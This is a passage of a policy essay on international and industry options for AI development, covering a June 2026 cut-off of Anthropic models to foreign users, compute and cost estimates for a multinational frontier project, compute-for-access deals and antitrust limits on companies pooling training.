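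The shared pre-training project does better here, because several companies would study each model and have a commercial reason to report problems. But every company would inherit any hidden flaw in the shared model, and the project would still have the best version first. The design's weakness is that much of the improvement in models now comes after pre-training. Either each company would have to pay for its own large-scale reinforcement learning, or the project would have to do it for them and gain the power that the design was supposed to deny it.

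Forethought's researchers disagree about whether a central project is desirable, partly because the answer depends on how fast AI progresses. If the leading project soon left all others behind, starting with several wouldn't prevent a concentration of power, and a well-governed winner would be better. If progress were slower, competitors could keep one another in check. The researcher who wrote the Intelsat plan has become more hesitant about it since the first draft, and now thinks it more likely that a software-driven intelligence explosion would be fairly mild and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment.

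### What happened to the allies in June 2026

America's allies have already learned how quickly they can lose access to American models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded on June 12 by disabling both for everyone. Many of its employees could no longer use the models they had helped build, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access. The European Commission said such measures shouldn't discriminate against partners.

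The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that the administration was worried about cybersecurity at home, not targeting the allies, and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. This is hardly reassuring for the allies, since good relations with Washington don't protect a country from a decision made for reasons unrelated to it.

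The simplest response is to keep importing American models but on better terms. In a separate essay on import deals, Leicht recommends this for most mid-sized countries and describes what could go wrong:

| Risk | Comparison | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier raises prices or offers weaker models | An awkward software vendor | The ability to switch between suppliers |
| The supplier diverts scarce compute to other uses | An oil cartel | Inference from many places, including some at home |
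| The supplier's government cuts off access | Russia and its gas | Secure domestic systems for vital uses, and a weaker model from a close ally as a fallback |

Open-weight models offer some of the same protection, because nobody can switch off a model that a country has already downloaded. But the best ones are Chinese, and future models may not be open. During an 18-day interruption, a slightly older model would have been a good substitute in most hospitals and companies, but it would be a poor one if the United States withheld its best models for years.

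### Could mid-sized countries train their own?

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries such as Canada, France, Germany and Japan should train frontier models together, without the United States. It calls them "bridge powers", meaning countries that have considerable talent and infrastructure but can't sustain frontier development alone. The project would have a few core facilities, and members could contribute money, compute, data or staff in return for rights to the models. The memo leaves voting rules and licensing details to the founders.

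A related article on the OECD's AI website, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Countries can share the cost of training a model, and then each can run it at home as much as it needs. Each country also gets a model that no foreign government can switch off, provided that it receives the weights and has enough chips to run them.

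It is doubtful whether these countries have enough compute to train a frontier model. The memo counts 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025, against 1,079,000 in the United States. These totals cover only known clusters and are far too low, since OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million by the end of that year, so the ratio of about 1 to 14 is more informative than either total.

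The memo relies mainly on future capacity. It counts the five planned European Gigafactories, which it projects will open by 2027, and Germany's Jupiter supercomputer. Together they would have about 524,000 chips. If each chip equals one H100, that is less than a third of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025. Running together for 100 days, the European chips could perform about 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP, or five times the compute used for Grok 4.

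That run would have been enormous in 2025. But if frontier runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in mid-2025, the largest will use about 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP by the start of 2028. The European run would use a tenth of that, which would put its model about ten months behind if its methods were equally good. If each new chip did the work of 2.5 H100s, the lag would be six or seven months. Both estimates assume that the Gigafactories, still unbuilt in mid-2026, open on time and that the project uses every chip for a single run.

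Experiments are the larger problem because they use most of a frontier developer's research compute. The table compares the memo's projections for 2026 with estimates of what leading developers are spending.

| Item | Memo's projection for 2026 | Spending by a leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Final training | $1.1 billion for one leading run | About $2.5 billion for all of OpenAI's final runs in 2026 |
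| Largest cluster | $5.7 billion to build | Up to $15 billion a year for Anthropic to rent one data center |
| All research compute | Not projected | About $25 billion for OpenAI in 2026 |

Abecassis and colleagues say that their figures cover single runs and clusters, and that a leading developer may pay for several in a year. Their projection for a training run is reasonable. But the European Union's commitments of just over €20 billion, which the memo cites as a foundation, would pay for only about a year of research compute at OpenAI's 2026 level. So the memo supports the claim that these countries could train one very good model, but not that they could stay at the frontier.

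The memo answers that a joint project need not match American spending. The project could look for new methods and specialize in reliable AI for governments and regulated industries, since DeepSeek and Mistral showed that developers can achieve a lot with smaller budgets. However, developers with little compute have stayed close to the frontier partly by distilling stronger models, and a project intended to end dependence on American AI can't rely on being able to distill American models.

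Its figures on talent are also less impressive than they look. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that total includes people born abroad who now work in California and would have to be persuaded to leave.

### What a serious attempt would cost

Leicht estimates that a project with a real chance of reaching the frontier would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. He isn't an expert on chips and offers the figures only as a guide to the order of magnitude.

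| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to keep voters' support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Renting or taking over compute until the data centers open | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

The largest item would buy about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or 7.5 million H100-equivalents if each chip equals 2.5 H100s. If OpenAI's stock doubled every year from the end of 2025, it would reach about 27 million H100-equivalents after four years. Half of that might serve customers, leaving the other half for research. The project would then have a bit more than half of OpenAI's research compute, enough to be a real competitor. But if OpenAI's stock tripled every year, its research compute would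 be about nine times the project's, and $500 billion wouldn't be enough.

Besides money, the project would need American chips, which Washington could refuse to sell. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the members threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials if the United States blocks sales. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the project. The project would also have to hire researchers from American companies, largely for their knowledge of those companies' methods, before tighter secrecy makes that knowledge harder to obtain.

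The likely members are also fewer than the memo suggests. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for security and could get a better deal by negotiating alone. That leaves the European Union, Canada and Australia. He expects that governments won't try, since few cabinets would risk $500 billion on a technology they still regard as speculative.

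A modest joint project that stays several months behind the frontier makes sense as insurance, as long as governments don't force their companies to use its models or expect it to catch up. Leicht sees little point in such a project. He argues that if the United States restricts its best models, a follower can't learn from them and won't be good enough, and that if it doesn't, importing them is cheaper. This overlooks short or partial restrictions like the one in June, when a somewhat weaker model would have been useful. In his essay on import deals, Leicht himself recommends keeping such a developer within a group of close allies as a fallback.

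### Trading chips and sites for access

The remaining option is for the allies to use their existing place in the chip supply chain and their sites for data centers. Under what Leicht calls "compute for access", a government would help American developers build data centers in return for a long-term agreement on which models the government itself could use and on what terms its companies could buy them. OpenAI's existing deals with individual countries are a start, but most are too small to supply a whole economy, and a broader technology deal between Britain and the United States has stalled.

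This would cost far less than a frontier project, but the US government can override a contract with a company, as it did in June. The allies would therefore need a promise from Washington and some way to punish a breach. The United States can cut off a model in a day, but if the allies stopped delivering chipmaking machines, existing factories would keep running and chip production would fall only over months or years. The allies' threat is strongest before AI becomes decisive, so they have a reason to negotiate soon and together.

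A copy of the weights in a secure data center that the ally controlled would be a stronger guarantee than any threat. It would also be another copy that could be stolen, and American developers would be reluctant to provide it. They might agree for a few government uses, such as defense against hackers, where an interruption would do the most harm.

Governments have begun to cooperate on AI, but so far on easier things than joint training. *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) reports on an American-led group that works on AI, advanced manufacturing and economic security. The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026) describes a new center through which five European countries will share good practice in military AI. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to do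 more to bring middle powers together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that by working together these countries can keep a meaningful choice between American and Chinese technology, even though none of them can match the United States or China alone. That is a more realistic aim than building a third frontier to rival those two, at least with the money now on offer.

### What stops companies from pooling

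Companies could pool their training without waiting for governments, but a leading company has little reason to share its main advantage. Renting compute from a competitor, as Anthropic does from SpaceX, gives one developer more chips for its models without a merger or shared weights.

Antitrust law is another obstacle. Competition authorities are likely to object if the few companies at the frontier merge, and Forethought cites this pressure as one reason a single project isn't inevitable. Even talk of cooperation carries some legal risk. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

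The suit is about slowing down, not pooling compute. American courts tend to be harsher on competitors who agree to produce less than on those who do research together, so a joint training run might be easier to defend than a joint pause. A project that did both would be in a more difficult position, since it would combine the companies' compute and then, if it worked as its supporters hope, use the lead to slow down.

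Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for sharing safety research, but merging all frontier training would almost certainly require an act of Congress or a project run by the government itself.

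Belfield thinks the US government is unlikely to take over the companies outright. Buying them at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would lead to long court fights. He expects the government to offer them contracts and a share of the profits instead. The companies would then have a say in the terms, along with the United States and its allies, and would probably insist on keeping the right to sell the models they trained.
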